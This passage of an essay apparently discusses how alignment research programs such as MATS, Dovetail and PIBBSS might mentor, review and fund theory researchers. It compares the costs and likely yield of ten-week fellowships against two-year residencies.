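Nanda can reasonably expect a paper from each fellow. All of his recent fellows have published one at a top machine learning conference, and they often use an extension of 3 to 12 months to finish it. Altair explained that this is harder for theorists because an experimenter can train a small model and analyse it within three months, and may have a coherent paper even if the results are surprising. But he knew of theorists who had got results that quickly, and was open to the idea that aiming for papers would have produced more results.

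He asked his fellows for explanations of existing research instead. Writing one shows trainees what they don't understand, but it takes time away from new results. He also wished he had asked for talks a few weeks into the program, so that the fellows could follow one another's work. In its 2025 call, Dovetail required some kind of write-up after ten weeks and planned for the group to produce something roughly every quarter after that.

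A research log would let a mentor check progress more often. At least one MATS mentor, who works on AI control, reviews fellows' logs with them every week. This could work for theory too. A researcher who had discussed methods at length with Paul Christiano advised theorists to produce something concrete every few days or weeks, such as a new algorithm or a case where the old one fails.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and its owner wants a rule for telling from the system's internal model whether the diamond is still there. Two cameras watch it. Each shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. The theorist might first propose that the diamond is there whenever both cameras show it, but this fails if someone has hacked both. Now suppose that a single hack affects both cameras:

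camera 1 = diamond OR hack

camera 2 = diamond OR hack

Swapping "diamond" and "hack" leaves both lines unchanged, so no rule based only on these formulas can tell a diamond from a hack. The theorist has learned that a useful model must include something else that distinguishes the two. This result would make a good log entry, and a mentor could check it in minutes, but it is far from enough for a paper.

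A reader of this advice objected that Darwin made no obvious progress in the year between his ideas of artificial and natural selection. He read, wrote, talked to breeders and stayed confused until he thought of the answer on a carriage ride. A program that required regular progress might have dropped him, but without any requirements it would struggle to distinguish someone like him from someone who was merely confused.

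In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth suggested that a project should usually focus on finding the right formal version of a vague idea, because he thought most of the value and difficulty lay there. A mentor could therefore also judge a trainee's work by whether the definition fits the examples that motivated it. One commenter warned that people can become so attached to a neat definition that they stop noticing what it leaves out.

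The Residency will test how well regular reviews suit theorists. Residents submit their work about every 12 weeks to a panel of staff and advisors, who want evidence they can review, not just written updates, according to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*. A resident who stays two years would have about eight reviews. A panel of theorists might accept a list of failed definitions as progress, but other reviewers might not.

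Theorists may also be reluctant to admit they are stuck. In 2023, MATS separated support from evaluation so that fellows could get help with problems they wouldn't take to their mentors. In the Residency, the staff who support residents also sit on the panel that reviews them.

### What to offer afterwards

The spring 2024 extension shows how much many alumni depend on further funding. Within five months of the program, a third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for doctorates, 17% had not found employment, and only 6% were working at technical AI safety organizations. Independent research can suit theorists well, but most people need grants to do it. A doctorate gives theorists several years of income if they can find a supervisor who will let them work on alignment.

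Helping people apply for grants is much cheaper than employing them, but it helps theorists only if the funders want theory. In the call for their joint residency, PIBBSS and Iliad offered to help academics write proposals for funders such as the UK AI Security Institute, aiming to get each project another 6 to 24 months of funding.

The MATS Residency offers different transition support for each track. Bridge residents get help finding jobs, Anchor residents get detailed advice halfway through their two-year stay, and Incubation residents get help raising money or closing their projects. All residents get four to eight weeks of light support at the end. None of this guarantees further employment, so an Anchor theorist could finish after two years with the same problem Demski had when he left MIRI.

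### Many short places or a few long ones

Longer positions give theorists more time but are expensive. The autumn 2026 MATS fellowship pays $5,000 a month, or about $11,500 for ten weeks, according to MATS. It also covers housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month of computing, though theorists need little computing. A two-year position in the Residency costs at least $310,000 in pay.

If pay were the only cost, $3.1 million would fund about 270 ten-week fellowships or ten two-year residencies. If 1% of the fellows became theorists because of their program, that would be 2.7 people. To match that, 27% of the residents would have to become theorists because of theirs, or 49% if they were paid at the top of the Residency's range.

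Much of the difference comes from the Residency's higher pay. Dovetail offered the same annual rate for its ten-week and one-year places. At the same rate of pay, a two-year place would cost only 10.4 times as much as a ten-week one.

| Ten-week fellows who become theorists | Success rate needed at the Residency's lowest pay | At its highest pay | At equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 49% | 10% |
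| 2% | 54% | 99% | 21% |
| 4% | Impossible | Impossible | 42% |
| 10% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

These figures make the longer places look worse than they should, because they leave out the cost of the fellowship's housing, meals and travel. If those costs brought a ten-week place to $25,000, a 1% success rate there would be equivalent to about 12% at the Residency's lowest pay, before adding residents' benefits.

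But people with a substantial body of work are more likely to be theorists already. If eight of ten residents were doing theory afterwards but six would have done it anyway, the Residency would have added only two theorists. MATS asks applicants what they would do if they weren't accepted, which should help it estimate how many theorists it adds.

Mentors' time may be an even tighter limit than money. At an hour a week each, 270 fellows would need 2,700 hours of mentoring. If each mentor took two fellows, the program would need 135 theory mentors, more than the 100 mentors MATS planned to have across all its tracks in summer 2026. Ten residents who already knew how to do research would need far fewer mentors.

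A program could also combine the two. With the same $3.1 million, it could pay for 100 ten-week places and then offer the six most promising fellows two years at $155,000. The first ten weeks would then serve as a long work trial, as at Dovetail, and give beginners a route to a longer place. But the organizers would have to choose the six after the fellows had spent only about four weeks on research, by Dovetail's estimate.
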